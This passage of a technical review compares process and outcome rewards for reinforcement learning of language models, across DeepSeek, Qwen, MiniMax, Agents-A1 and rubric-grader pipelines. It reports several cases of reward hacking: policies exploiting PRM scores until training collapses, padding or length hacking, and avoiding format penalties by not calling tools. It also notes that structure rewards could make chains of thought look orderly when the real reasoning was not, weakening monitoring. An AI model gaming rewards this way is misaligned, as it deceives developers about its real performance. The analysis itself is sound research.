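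The Qwen team continued to develop PRMs. It kept only the solutions for which sampling and a language-model judge placed the first error at the same step, about 40% of the data. A PRM trained on these solutions found errors about as well as one trained on the full set with the judge's labels. The team then released its trained PRMs. The paper criticizes one kind of label, and its experiments cover ranking and error-finding rather than reinforcement learning.

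A model can judge steps more easily when it has a correct solution to refer to. Han and colleagues asked their judges whether each of 100 solutions was right. With a correct reference solution, the judges agreed with an automatic check on 91 to 93 of them. With an incorrect one, they agreed on 51, 60 and 81. Cliff therefore has the judge solve each problem first and ignores its verdicts on any problem the judge gets wrong. This makes the step scores more reliable, but only on problems with checkable answers, where an outcome reward is already available. It does not help with tasks such as open-ended writing, for which DeepSeek says it had no reliable reward of any kind.

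### Errors that the model goes on to fix

Du and colleagues argue that a value function (critic) might teach the wrong lesson even if it scores every step perfectly, and the argument applies to PRMs too. Suppose a policy adding the primes below 20 writes that 41 plus 17 is 57, checks the sum, corrects it to 58 and finishes at 77. A step score penalises the slip. But a model that never makes slips in training gets no practice noticing and fixing them, which it will need to do on harder problems. An outcome reward reinforces the whole sequence, including the check and the correction.

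The argument is strongest against scoring each step for correctness. If each step is instead scored by how much it changes the probability of success, a mistake loses credit and its correction earns the credit back, so the policy still has a reason to learn to correct itself. Even so, the argument explains why a developer that wants long, self-correcting reasoning might prefer not to score the steps. DeepSeek reports that R1-Zero learned to check and reconsider its work when only the answer and the format earned reward.

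Cliff avoids most of this problem by looking for mistakes only in failed attempts. If the policy recovers and reaches the right answer, every token keeps its positive advantage.

### Exploiting the scorer

DeepSeek based its third reason on experience with learned rewards in general. In the last stage of R1's reinforcement learning, it used human-preference rewards only in the final 400 of 1,700 training steps, because it found that longer training on them could lead to reward hacking. Those reward models judged whole responses or summaries, so this is indirect evidence about PRMs.

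A learned scorer is vulnerable partly because the policy changes during training. Liu and colleagues find that most reward models can become significantly less accurate when the subject, difficulty or even format of the reasoning differs from their training data. Reinforcement learning pushes the policy towards whatever earns reward, including unfamiliar kinds of text that the scorer wrongly rates highly.

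Adding up step scores makes reward hacking worse, because the policy can increase its reward by writing more steps. PURE, a 2025 method from Cheng and colleagues, replaces the sum with an approximate minimum, so restating the problem several times brings no more reward than restating it once. Cheng and colleagues still considered hacking inevitable when the process reward model is the only source of reward, so they added a check of the final answer on 10% of the data.

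Gadetsky and colleagues used PURE to compare a human-labelled PRM with an unsupervised one, both trained on the solutions in PRM800K. With the human-labelled PRM, the Qwen2.5-Math-7B policy exploited the step scores so quickly that training collapsed in fewer than 50 iterations, and they could not evaluate the result even when they mixed in answer checks. Training the 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model with that PRM collapsed after several hundred iterations. With the unsupervised PRM, both mathematics models completed training on step scores alone with no sign of hacking. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B exploited both PRMs before training ended.

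The training algorithm and the solutions were the same in both cases, so the difference must come from how the PRMs learned to score. This is evidence against DeepSeek's claim that reward hacking is inevitable. It does not yet show how to build a safe PRM, because Gadetsky and colleagues have not fully explained why their version is harder to exploit, and the Qwen2.5-7B result shows that its protection is limited.

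A PRM can also be useful before the policy learns to exploit it. At the last checkpoint before collapse, the 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on the human-labelled PRM averaged 45.8% on three mathematics tests, compared with 43.2% for the same model trained on answer checks. A developer could stop training before the collapse, but would need a trustworthy measure of progress to know when. They also could not train for thousands of steps, as DeepSeek did with R1-Zero.

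### Collapse when step scores are the only reward

Ding and colleagues found a different failure when they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on process advantages alone. Its answers grew shorter and shorter until they were meaningless strings. The scores came from Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, one of the Qwen team's released PRMs, so label filtering had not prevented the problem.

Their explanation is that below-average scores early in a solution accumulate. Suppose the first 20 tokens of a solution each have an advantage of −0.2 and the next token, which starts a good idea, has an advantage of +1. The total is −4 + 1 = −3, so the update makes the passage as a whole less likely, and the policy reaches the good idea less often. In general, if the t tokens before a good one have an average advantage of −a, and the good one has an advantage of b, the passage becomes less likely when

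a · t > b

The longer the weak opening, the better the idea has to be to survive it. A policy can escape the penalties by writing less.

Ding and colleagues conclude that even perfectly accurate step scores would be unsafe as the only reward when training uses them as relative advantages, but their evidence does not establish this. They call the mechanism a hypothesis, and one collapsed run is not enough to distinguish it from ordinary hacking, in which the policy finds short strings that the PRM happens to rate well. Gadetsky's runs also used no outcome reward, yet they succeeded. They used a different PRM and a different way of turning scores into advantages, so collapse is a risk of particular combinations rather than a general result of training on step scores.

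PRPO's remedy is to shift every token's process advantage by an amount that depends on the outcome:

advantage of a token = (PRM score − 0.5) / 0.289 + (outcome reward − the group's mean outcome reward)

The constants are the mean and standard deviation of a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. If half the attempts in a group succeed, the second term is +0.5 for a success and −0.5 for a failure. A step that the PRM scores at 0.9 then gets about +1.9 in a successful attempt and +0.9 in a failed one. A step scored at 0.3 gets about −0.2 and −1.2. Good steps in failed attempts therefore still earn credit, but the outcome raises or lowers the total for every step in an attempt.

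### What the remedies gain

The table compares policies trained on outcome rewards alone with the same policies trained with step scores. The PRPO figures are percentages of MATH problems solved. The PURE figures come from Gadetsky's runs with the unsupervised PRM and are averages over three mathematics tests.

| Method | Policy | Outcome reward only | With step scores | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
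| PRPO | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 61.2 | 64.4 | 3.2 |
| PRPO | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 69.8 | 72.0 | 2.2 |
| PURE, step scores only | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 43.2 | 47.3 | 4.1 |
| PURE, step scores only | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 52.6 | 54.3 | 1.7 |
| PURE, step scores only | Qwen2.5-7B (before hacking) | 47.7 | 48.6 | 0.9 |

All five gains are modest, and for both methods the larger mathematics model gained less. The MATH test in the PRPO experiments has 500 problems, so each accuracy has a standard error of about two percentage points. Ding and colleagues also ran PURE themselves and got 64.2% and 71.4%, close enough to PRPO's scores that chance could explain the differences.

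Adding the average of a solution's step scores to its outcome reward, without crediting individual steps, did almost as well as PRPO, scoring 64.0% on the smaller model and 71.0% on the larger. Crediting particular steps added between 0.4 and 1.0 points, so most of PRPO's gain over outcome training is available from a single reward per solution. The PRM seems to have helped mainly by giving higher scores to better-reasoned solutions.

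Han and colleagues report larger gains, with Cliff beating GRPO by 7% across 12 combinations of policy, judge and task. The tasks covered mathematics and programming. Both policies, Qwen3-4B-Base and Phi-4-mini-Instruct, were small, but the judges included much larger models with 27 and 32 billion parameters.

Cliff changes GRPO very little. In an example with two attempts of 100 tokens each, one succeeds and the other goes wrong after 60 tokens. GRPO gives every token in the successful attempt an advantage of +1 and every token in the failed attempt −1. Cliff resets the failed attempt's 60 correct tokens to 0. The average over all 200 tokens is then (100 − 40) / 200 = 0.3, which Cliff subtracts from each token's advantage so that the advantages average zero again. The successful attempt ends at +0.7, the correct opening of the failed attempt at −0.3 and the rest of it at −1.3. Training still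 slightly discourages the correct opening, but much less than under GRPO.

Han and colleagues call the design naturally resistant to reward hacking, because a policy can do no better than avoid all mistakes. Their own settings suggest some caution about that claim. They set Cliff's parameter for giving sound openings positive credit to zero, because higher values encouraged length hacking, in which the policy gains by writing more. They also treat any attempt that exceeds the length limit as wrong from the first token, partly to discourage length hacking.

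### Faulty scorers or a faulty idea

Most of the recorded failures came from particular scorers or from how their scores were used. Sampling mislabels steps, especially on hard problems. The human-labelled PRM ruined Qwen2.5-Math-7B within 50 iterations, but a replacement trained on the same solutions improved the model. Changing only where the steps end raised one policy from 2.4% to 64.4%. Such large improvements would be unlikely if step-level reward were unworkable in itself.

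DeepSeek's objection to the extra computation is harder to answer with a better scorer. In the PRPO experiments, a training step on the 1.5-billion-parameter model took 46.8 seconds without the PRM and 80.8 seconds with it, an increase of 73%, and the PRM needed its own server. Ding and colleagues consider this acceptable, partly because three training runs could share the server with almost no further delay. But they did not give the GRPO baseline 73% more training time, so their comparison does not show whether the PRM was a better use of the compute than longer training. Cliff also needs extra compute, because it runs a judge once to solve each problem and again to read each attempt.

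DeepSeek already had a check that took almost no computation to run, and training with it had brought R1-Zero to 77.9% on AIME. It concluded that a PRM's advantages were limited compared with the computation it added, which could be true even of an accurate PRM that could not be exploited. This reasoning depends on having a check like DeepSeek's, and is much weaker for long tasks in which successes are rare or no program can recognise one.

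## Rule-based rewards and penalties for intermediate behaviour

MiniMax, a Chinese developer, trains its M2 models on long tasks such as repairing software and researching questions on the web, and says it uses a process reward to do so. The M2 series is the clearest case of a developer applying that term to the training of a released model. MiniMax mentioned the reward when it released M2.5 in February 2026, and *The MiniMax-M2 Series*, published in May, gives a formula that includes it.

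As MiniMax describes it, its process reward consists mostly of penalties for behaviour that a program could detect, such as a badly formed tool call. It is not a PRM of the kind that DeepSeek rejected.

### The parts of MiniMax's reward

An M2 model works in steps. Each step is one completion, meaning everything the model writes before the surrounding software responds. It may contain reasoning, a tool call, a message to another agent or some mixture of these. The reward for a step is

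r_t = α · r_process + β · r_speed + r_perf

where α and β set the weight of the first two terms.

The last term, r_perf, is an outcome reward for performance on the task. For a bug fix, MiniMax runs tests that failed before the fix and should now pass, along with tests that passed before and should still pass.

MiniMax's process term penalises mixing languages and errors in the format of tool calls, and rewards "well-structured intermediate reasoning steps". A program can check for the two penalised behaviours by identifying the language of each word and trying to parse each call. MiniMax does not define good structure or explain what measures it, so the process reward may not be entirely rule-based. A rule could look for numbered steps, but judging whether they were in a sensible order would take a grader.

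The speed term compares the time an attempt took with a reference time:

r_speed = h(T_completion / T_baseline)

The function h falls as the ratio rises, so faster attempts earn more. Suppose an agent needs three web pages that each take 20 seconds to load. Requesting them one after another takes a minute, while requesting them together takes 20 seconds. The agent writes about the same number of tokens either way, so a penalty on length would hardly distinguish the two attempts. Raschka also argues in *MiniMax M2 Technical Report Notes* that elapsed time matters in its own right, and that most evaluations overlook it because they count tokens and correct answers.

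MiniMax lists the speed reward separately from the process reward, although both depend on how the model did the task. The speed reward is based on total time, which is known only at the end, so it doesn't show which step was slow. The formula includes a speed reward at every step, but if it were applied that way, attempts with more steps would receive it more often, which would work against the goal of finishing quickly. It seems more likely that MiniMax applies it once per attempt.

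### Reward-to-go

A step can affect everything that happens after it, so MiniMax does not judge a step by its own reward alone. It uses reward-to-go, which adds up the rewards from that step to the end of the attempt:

G_t = r_t + γ · r_(t+1) + γ² · r_(t+2) + …

The discount factor γ makes distant rewards count for less when it is below 1.

In this illustrative example, an agent completes a task in three steps but makes a malformed tool call along the way. The agent receives a reward of 1 at the last step for success and a process reward of −1 for the malformed call. The weights are α = 0.2 and β = 0, and there is no discount.

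| Step | Reward at this step | Reward-to-go |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Finds the right file | 0 | 0 − 0.2 + 1 = 0.8 |
| 2. Makes a malformed call | −0.2 | −0.2 + 1 = 0.8 |
| 3. Corrects the call and finishes | 1 | 1.0 |

The penalty does not count against step 3, because that step came afterwards. It does count against step 1, although finding the right file did not cause the malformed call. Reward-to-go uses only the order of events. It excludes rewards that came before an action, since the action cannot have caused them, but it does not identify which earlier action was responsible for a later reward.

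MiniMax then subtracts a baseline. The baseline is a single number for the whole attempt, so it cannot separate step 1 from step 2, but comparing the attempt with others can. Suppose a second attempt begins with an identical first step and makes no formatting error, so its reward-to-go is 1 at every step. If the baseline for both attempts is 0.9, the average of their totals, the advantages are as follows.

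| Step | Attempt with the malformed call | Attempt without it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.1 | +0.1 |
| 2 | −0.1 | +0.1 |
| 3 | +0.1 | +0.1 |

The two updates to step 1 cancel, while at step 2 training discourages the malformed call and encourages the correct one. Over many attempts, the penalty therefore mostly affects the step that caused it. As with GRPO, the updates cancel exactly only when the attempts share the same text.

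If the only reward came at the end and there were no discount, reward-to-go would give every step the same return, just as applying one outcome score to the whole trajectory does. The process term adds rewards at intermediate steps, so returns can differ between steps.

A discount would also give steps different amounts of credit, but only by their distance from the end. MiniMax includes the discount factor γ in its formula for the return but not in its formula for the advantage. If γ were 0.99, an action taken 1,000 steps before the end would receive about 0.004% of the final reward. Since MiniMax describes trajectories with thousands of actions, any discount it applies is probably very slight.

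### When small rewards add up

Summing the rewards also lets a small weight have a large effect on a long attempt. At α = 0.2, five malformed calls cancel the reward for success. With six, the first step of a successful attempt has a return of −0.2, so training would favour a failed attempt with no formatting errors, whose first step has a return of 0. A limit on the total penalty would prevent this, but MiniMax does not mention one.

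Positive rewards can cause the opposite problem by encouraging the policy to pad its output with extra steps, as summed PRM scores can. If each well-structured step earned 1, 100 such steps would add 20 to the return at α = 0.2, far more than success is worth. The speed reward would discourage some of this padding, since extra steps take time. Even so, MiniMax must either keep the reward for structure very small or limit it in some way it has not described, because otherwise its models would have learned to pad.

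Penalties can be exploited in a different way, because a model can avoid every malformed tool call by calling no tools. Only the performance reward encourages tool calls, and early in training the model rarely succeeds and makes many formatting errors. A heavy format penalty at that stage could teach it to stop calling tools.

### What the M2 reports establish

MiniMax does not give values for α, β or γ, specify the shape of h, or report an experiment that removes one of the reward terms. The same report contains controlled comparisons of other design choices, including the attention mechanism and the size of the model's expert modules. MiniMax also tested what happens when the model loses its reasoning from earlier turns. Without a similar test of the process reward, readers cannot tell whether it helped the models, or by how much.

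MiniMax claims that process rewards substantially improve the granularity of credit assignment. This is true by construction, since a reward at every step is more granular than one at the end, but it is not a measured improvement in performance.

The evidence for the speed reward is only slightly better. When MiniMax released M2.5, it reported that the average time per task on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, had fallen from 31.3 minutes with M2.1 to 22.8. This 27% reduction in time is equivalent to the 37% gain in speed that MiniMax advertises. Tokens per task fell by only 5%, from 3.72 to 3.52 million, so shorter output explains little of the change. Learning to call tools in parallel could explain more of it, and MiniMax lists it as one cause. But MiniMax also credits its serving speed, and M2.5 differs from M2.1 in more than its rewards.

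MiniMax's descriptions of the process reward also changed between February and May. The M2.5 announcement refers to a "process reward mechanism for end-to-end monitoring of generation quality", a phrase so broad that it could include a model that grades every step. MiniMax's *Forge* (2026), a post from the same month about the company's training system, gives more concrete examples, which are penalties for mixing languages and for specific tool-calling errors. It doesn't mention a reward for well-structured reasoning.

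MiniMax may have added the reward for structure with M2.7, the latest model in the May report, or may have used it earlier without mentioning it, since the February post offers its two penalties only as examples. The May report discusses the rewards for the series as a whole and does not assign them to particular models. Of the three, only the two penalties are documented for M2.5.

In another edition of MiniMax's *Forge*, the advantage formula adds up only the speed and performance rewards, although the text below it lists the process reward as part of the same framework. The formula in the May report includes all three. The omission could be a simplification or a mistake, but the text of both editions makes clear that MiniMax used a process reward.

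MiniMax released a successor, M3, in June 2026. The launch post describes training the model with simulated users who change their requirements and give feedback, but it does not describe the rewards, so it is unclear from the post whether M3's training still used the process reward.

### Language and format in DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek used a similar rule more than a year earlier, in the project that led it to reject PRMs. R1-Zero, the model it trained with rules alone, sometimes switched between English and Chinese in the middle of its reasoning. For R1, DeepSeek therefore added what *DeepSeek-R1* calls a "language consistency reward":

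language reward = words in the target language / all words in the chain of thought

DeepSeek rewarded each chain of thought for the proportion of its words that were in the target language. If the target was English, a chain of thought with 900 English words out of 1,000 earned 0.9. DeepSeek added this score directly to the rest of the reward, for both reasoning tasks and general requests.

MiniMax penalises the same behaviour but gives a different reason. It presents its process reward as a way to assign credit in long trajectories, whereas DeepSeek wanted reasoning that people could read. DeepSeek used its language reward even though the reward slightly reduced the model's performance in its experiments. Developers may therefore reward intermediate behaviour for reasons other than capability, so using such a reward is not evidence that it improved the model's performance.

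MiniMax attaches its penalty to a single step, while DeepSeek computes one reward for the whole chain of thought. DeepSeek trains with GRPO on that reward, so a switch into Chinese in one sentence lowers the advantage of every token in the attempt.

GRPO can also greatly amplify small differences in the language reward. Suppose all 16 attempts at a problem are correct and properly formatted. Fifteen are entirely in English, and one has 2% of its words in Chinese. The rewards differ by only 0.02, but GRPO divides by their standard deviation, which is also tiny. The mixed attempt gets an advantage of −3.9 and the others get about +0.26. The advantages would be the same if the mixed attempt were wrong and the other fifteen right.

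The effect of a secondary reward depends on the algorithm as well as the reward's weight. When a model has mastered a problem, its attempts are all correct, so the language reward determines the whole update. DeepSeek does not say whether this contributed to the loss of performance. MiniMax's printed formula subtracts a baseline without dividing by the standard deviation, so a difference of 0.02 would stay at 0.02.

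DeepSeek rewarded R1-Zero for putting its reasoning inside tags, and gave this format reward the same weight as the accuracy reward. The rule checks only the layout of the response, so nonsense between the tags would score the same as good reasoning. DeepSeek chose it partly to observe how the model's reasoning developed without constraints on its content.

### Search penalties and failed attempts in Agents-A1

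*Scaling the Horizon, Not the Parameters* (2026), from a team at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, describes a more recent pipeline that uses several rewards for intermediate behaviour. The team started from one of Alibaba's Qwen models and trained a separate teacher for each domain, some of them with reinforcement learning. It then used on-policy distillation to transfer the teachers' skills to the final model, Agents-A1, an agent with 35 billion parameters. Agents-A1 never receives the process rewards directly, so any effect they have on it comes through its teachers.

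The teacher for web search earned a reward for a correct answer, as judged by a language model, minus two penalties:

- The efficiency penalty begins after a fixed number of search rounds and grows by the same amount with each further round.
- The repetition penalty applies when the agent repeats a search or reopens a page within a recent window. It has a maximum per trajectory.

In a hypothetical example where each round after the 30th reduces the reward by 0.01, an agent that finds the right answer in round 80 loses half of its reward for correctness. The penalty works like a length penalty, except that it counts rounds instead of tokens, so the model can reason at length between searches without losing reward.

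Both rules can penalise sensible behaviour. An agent might reopen a page because it failed to load the first time, or need 80 rounds because the question is hard. The free rounds, the limited window and the cap all reduce this problem. But the cap applies only to the repetition penalty, and the team mentions no limit on the efficiency penalty. In the example above, that penalty would cancel the whole reward for a correct answer by round 130.

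The search teacher's third secondary reward was for giving the final answer in the expected format. It is not a process reward, even in the broadest sense, because it depends on the result rather than the steps.

For the teacher that specialised in calling tools, the team used what it calls a "process score". This is the share of a task's rubric items that the attempt satisfied, as judged by a language model. It comes from a grader instead of a rule, but the way the team used it is unusual. Only failed attempts receive it:

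advantage = outcome advantage + 0.5 × process advantage (failed attempts only)

The team calculates the process advantage by comparing failed attempts with one another. Successful attempts already satisfy every rubric item, so the team reasons that adding the score to them would count the same achievement twice. The table gives an example of four attempts at a task with ten rubric items.

| Attempt | Items satisfied | Outcome advantage | Process part | Total |
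|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 10 | +1.73 | none | +1.73 |
| Near miss | 8 | −0.58 | +0.61 | about 0 |
| Partial failure | 5 | −0.58 | 0 | −0.58 |
| Bad failure | 2 | −0.58 | −0.61 | −1.19 |

With outcome rewards alone, training would discourage all three failures equally. With the process score added, training barely affects the near miss and discourages the worst attempt about twice as much as before. The difference is greater when every attempt fails, because the outcome advantages are then all zero and the model can learn only from the process score.

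The rubric score suits the team's data, a set of 64 hard tasks on which the model often came close to succeeding but earned no outcome reward. It also addresses the case where successes are rare, which is where DeepSeek's argument for relying on outcome checks is weakest. However, the team describes the score as a measure of partial completion. If the rubric items concern how much of the task got done, the score is closer to a graded outcome reward than to a judgement of the steps.

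### Whether a format penalty is a process reward

The pipelines use different names for similar signals.

| Pipeline | Developer's term | What it measures | Where it lands |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2 series | Process reward | Language mixing, tool-call format, structure of reasoning | The step and those before it |
| MiniMax M2 series | Task completion time reward | Time relative to a reference | Probably the whole trajectory |
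| DeepSeek-R1 | Language consistency reward | Share of words in the target language | Whole trajectory |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Format reward | Tags around the reasoning | Whole trajectory |
| Agents-A1, search teacher | Search behavior penalties | Extra rounds, repeated searches and page reads | Whole trajectory |
| Agents-A1, tool-calling teacher | Process score | Share of rubric items satisfied | Whole trajectory, failures only |

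A format penalty arguably fits the definition of a process reward because it makes the reward depend on the steps as well as the result. Two attempts can produce the same correct program and still earn different rewards because one of them included a malformed tool call. MiniMax's design also applies the penalty at the step where the error occurred, which is how people usually picture a process reward.

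A malformed call also has a practical effect: the tool cannot run it, so the agent learns nothing from that step and has to try again. A format check tests only whether the step was valid, but it is more reliable than most PRMs because the software that runs the tool defines what counts as valid.

The argument against these rules is that they don't check whether the reasoning is correct. If a model adding primes writes that 41 plus 17 is 57, a language rule or a format rule won't penalize the error as long as the sentence is in English, whereas a PRM is designed to catch it.

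This objection also weakens MiniMax's rationale. Suppose an agent formats every call correctly but edits the wrong file at turn 3 and fails the task 50 turns later. The format penalty is zero at every step, so training spreads the blame for the failure as evenly as it would without a process reward. The penalty helps only with failures that involve the behaviour it detects. Such failures may be common early in training, but they should become rarer as the model learns to format its calls, and the harder part of the credit assignment problem would remain.

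Using the term so broadly would also make process rewards look much more common, but only because it would include almost any rule about a model's output. DeepSeek published R1 as a model trained without PRMs, and its report uses "process-based" to refer to learned reward models. If rules about tags and language count, R1 was trained with process rewards.

Some of these rules fit the term "process reward" better than others. The check on tool calls fits best, because a malformed call is a failed step. Repeated searches are usually wasteful but sometimes justified, so a penalty for them is only a rough measure of whether a step was useful. Reasoning that mixes languages can still be sound, and DeepSeek's results suggest that suppressing the mixing slightly harms performance. The rule requiring tags around R1-Zero's reasoning fits least well, because the tags give no information about any step.

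MiniMax's reward for well-structured reasoning could be closer to a process reward than any of these if a grader assesses whether each step follows sensibly from the last, but it could also be a formatting rule. MiniMax has published too little to tell. The M2 series is therefore good evidence that a developer rewards intermediate behaviour in production, but not that it scores whether the reasoning is correct.

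Rewards for consistent language and for good structure both train a model to write its reasoning in a particular way, which matters more than what the rewards are called to someone who reads that reasoning to monitor the model. Some closed developers have policies against such training. DeepSeek's language rule makes the text easier to read and is fairly easy to assess, because its formula is public and does not reward any particular conclusion. A reward for appearing well structured is more concerning, because a model could learn to write orderly reasoning even when the process that led to its answer was disorderly.

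## Graders that read the whole trajectory

A language-model grader can judge things a rule cannot, such as whether an agent needed the tool it called or whether its report answers the question. Several published pipelines rely on such graders for tasks with no checkable answer. Whether a grader's score counts as a process reward depends on how much of the trajectory the grader is given, and the best-documented graders are given only the finished answer.

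### From a rubric to a reward

A rubric is usually written for a single task. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), a language model writes each rubric from a question and a reference answer, giving every item a description and a weight. Essential items cover facts or safety checks without which the response is invalid. Other items cover key reasoning, optional points of style, and common mistakes. The model is also instructed to include an item on reasoning before the final answer when the task calls for it, so a rubric that is mostly about the answer can include a criterion about the process.

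The grader receives the task, the rubric and some part of the trajectory, and gives a verdict on each rubric item. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), the grader copies the criterion, writes a sentence or two of explanation and awards 0, 0.5 or 1. For some items, it only extracts the relevant value from the response and passes it to a scoring program, which checks whether the value is correct.

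Training needs one number, so something has to combine the verdicts. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), a method for training agents that write research reports, takes a weighted mean:

rubric reward = Σ w_i · s_i / Σ w_i

where s_i is the score on item i, between 0 and 1, and w_i is the item's importance. This rubric reward makes up half of the total. Format and citation quality contribute 20% each, and the use of search contributes 10%. An item that carries a tenth of the rubric's weight can therefore change the total reward by at most 0.05.

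### Five items and one number

Suppose a user asks an agent how fast a company's revenue grew last year. The rubric has five items of equal weight, three about the steps and two about the result. Two attempts reach the same correct answer.

| Item | Concerns | Attempt A | Attempt B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searches for the company's annual report | Step | 1 | 1 |
| Opens the report itself, not a news summary | Step | 1 | 0 |
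| Checks the figures against a second source | Step | 0 | 0 |
| Gives the right growth rate | Result | 1 | 1 |
| States which years it compared | Result | 1 | 1 |
| Reward | | 4/5 | 3/5 |

An outcome reward would score only the two result items, so both attempts would earn full marks, both advantages would be zero, and the model would learn nothing from the pair. With all five items, the mean score is 0.7 and the standard deviation is 0.1, so GRPO gives attempt A an advantage of +1 and attempt B an advantage of −1. The attempts differ only in that A opened the original report.

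But the reward of 4/5 arrives once, at the end, and every token in attempt A gets the same +1, including the tokens where the agent accepted a figure it had not checked. Every token in attempt B gets −1, including those in its correct calculation. The rubric changes what the reward assesses, but not where in the trajectory it is applied. The score depends partly on the process, so it is a process reward in the broad sense, but it does little to solve the credit assignment problem.

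Summing the grader's scores discards some of the detail in them. *Clearing the FoG* (2026), a research method for agents that retrieve facts from a knowledge graph, keeps some of that detail by adding the reward for evidence to the turn that found it. Each turn's return is its own process reward plus the outcome reward for the whole trajectory. In attempt A, with each item worth 0.2, the search and the opening of the report would each get 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6, and the turn that writes the answer would get 0.4.

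However, some criteria don't clearly apply to any one turn. Attempt A, for example, failed the third item because it never consulted a second source. A single score for the whole trajectory can easily reflect that omission, which is one reason to prefer such a score even when credit could be assigned to individual turns.

An attempt that took all three steps and stated the years, but got the growth rate wrong, would also earn 4/5. If each result item had a weight of 3, attempt A would earn 8/9 and this attempt 6/9, so a developer who cares mainly about results has to give the result items more weight.

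### What developers show their graders

Moonshot used the policy as its own grader when it trained Kimi K2, released in July 2025. For creative writing and other open-ended requests, the policy wrote several responses, then acted as critic and compared them in pairs. The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) describes three sets of rubrics for these comparisons. One set expressed the values Moonshot wants in an assistant, another was meant to eliminate reward hacking, and human annotators wrote the third for particular kinds of instruction. Moonshot let the critic weigh the criteria against its own priors instead of giving it a fixed formula.

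The K2 critic ranks responses, which probably include any working the model wrote, since Moonshot tested K2 in a non-thinking mode without a separate chain of thought. Depth of reasoning is one of the qualities the rubrics are meant to encourage. The training objective compares each response's reward with the average for that prompt, so a ranking affects the whole response.

Another of K2's graders serves as a reward model and checks a response sentence by sentence for factual claims that nothing in the context supports. The training objective allows only one reward per response, so these verdicts must also be combined into a single number. Moonshot used its broadest grading of trajectories to filter training examples. A grader compared simulated tool-use trajectories with the rubric for each task, and Moonshot kept only the successful ones for K2 to imitate.

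DeepSeek's proof-writing model is harder to classify. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a verifier that receives a problem, a proof and a rubric. The verifier lists the faults it finds, then scores the proof 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if the logic is sound but there are minor errors or gaps, and 0 if it has a fatal flaw. They used this score to train the model that writes the proofs. The lead author, Zhihong Shao, was among the R1 contributors with earlier experience of PRMs.

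The verifier judges every step of the proof, as in process supervision, but it supplies an outcome reward under the definition of a trajectory used so far. This is because the proof is the result the user asked for. In earlier work that scored the steps of a solution, the solution was everything the model had written. A reasoning model may write a long chain of thought, with abandoned approaches, before it writes a proof, and the verifier's listed inputs do not include that chain of thought. The verifier therefore trains the model to write sound arguments without directly judging how the model found them.

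StepFun, another Chinese developer, also shows its grader the final product. The *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) covers a 32-billion-parameter agent that plans, searches the web and writes long reports. Scoring each report on a full rubric with a large model would take dozens of calls. StepFun considered this too expensive, so it trained a smaller judge to imitate a strong model's scores and explanations. Each training example consists of a query, a rubric and a report. After each attempt, the judge scores the report and the policy receives one weighted reward.

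StepFun credits this training with improving planning, reflection and checking across sources, although the judge reads only the final report. An agent that checks its sources tends to write better reports, so rewarding the report can indirectly reinforce the checking. In the five-item example, StepFun's judge could score only the last two items unless the report described the research. StepFun uses a critic to spread the final reward over the tokens, which does not require the judge to read the steps.

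DeepSeek has also moved towards graders for its general models. For tasks that are hard to verify, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports replacing conventional reward models, which output only a number, with rubrics and a grader that reasons before it scores. The policy itself is the grader, and reinforcement learning improves its grading and its task performance together. DeepSeek writes that the grader evaluates "policy trajectories", a wider term than responses or proofs, but does not specify whether those trajectories include the chain of thought. DeepSeek uses the grader to train specialist models, then transfers their abilities to the final model by on-policy distillation, so the released model learns from rubric scores only through the specialists.

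NVIDIA gives figures for the scale of its training but few details of the graders. It trained Nemotron 3 Super with 21 verifiers and 37 datasets, generating about 1.2 million attempts. Its developer guide uses "verifier" for any code that scores outputs or trajectories, whether by running tests, simulating an environment or asking a language model. The 21 verifiers may therefore include language-model graders as well as programs, and the count reveals little about what each one reads.

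| Pipeline | Given to the grader | Tool calls | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2, open-ended tasks | Pairs of responses, rubrics | Not described | No separate one in the mode tested |
| Kimi K2, filtering of tool-use examples | Simulated trajectory, rubric | Yes | Not specified |
| DeepSeekMath-V2 | Problem, proof, rubric | No | Not among the inputs |
| Step-DeepResearch | Query, final report, rubric | No | No |
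| DeepSeek-V4 | "Policy trajectories", rubric-guided data | Probably, on tasks with tools | Not specified |
| Nemotron 3 Super | Varies by verifier | Not specified | Not specified |

Only DeepSeek-V4's description suggests that a grader scored more than the answer during reinforcement learning, and its wording can be read in several ways. The table leaves out the Qwen and GLM families, Kimi K3 and Mistral Large 4, so it shows how some prominent developers have used graders but cannot establish what is typical in 2026.

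### Step-level criteria as a commercial product

Scale, which sells training data to AI developers, has published a clearer case of a grader that reads the steps. *Improving Multi-Turn Tool Use with GRPO* (Dumitru, Rane and colleagues, April 2026) describes training an agent on 3,000 of the company's tasks. The tasks involve tools such as calendars, email and customer databases, and each has a rubric with criteria for both the steps and the result.

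The team trained Qwen2.5-14B as the policy, updating only a small set of added parameters. The grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, read the sequence of tool calls and the outputs, and marked each item pass or fail. The reward was the share of essential items passed, so an attempt that passed three of five earned 0.6. The team then tested the model on MCP Atlas, a benchmark of tasks that require several tools.

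| Measure on MCP Atlas | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage of rubric items | 23.5% | 30.4% |
| Tasks scoring at least 0.50 | 15.8% | 31.9% |
| Tasks scoring at least 0.75 | 7.7% | 17.3% |

The share of tasks above each threshold roughly doubled. The experiment compares the trained model only with the untrained one, and not with a model trained on the result items alone, so nobody can tell how much the step items contributed. The benchmark also scores attempts against rubrics, so the test measures much the same thing as the reward.

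Dumitru and colleagues argue that the model would have learned little from an outcome reward, because more than 85% of attempts did not fully solve the task. Partial credit helps when a whole group fails, but how often that happens depends on group size and how much the tasks vary in difficulty. If every attempt had an independent 15% chance of success, about 27% of groups of eight would contain no success. The share would be higher if the successes were concentrated on a few easy tasks, as they often are.

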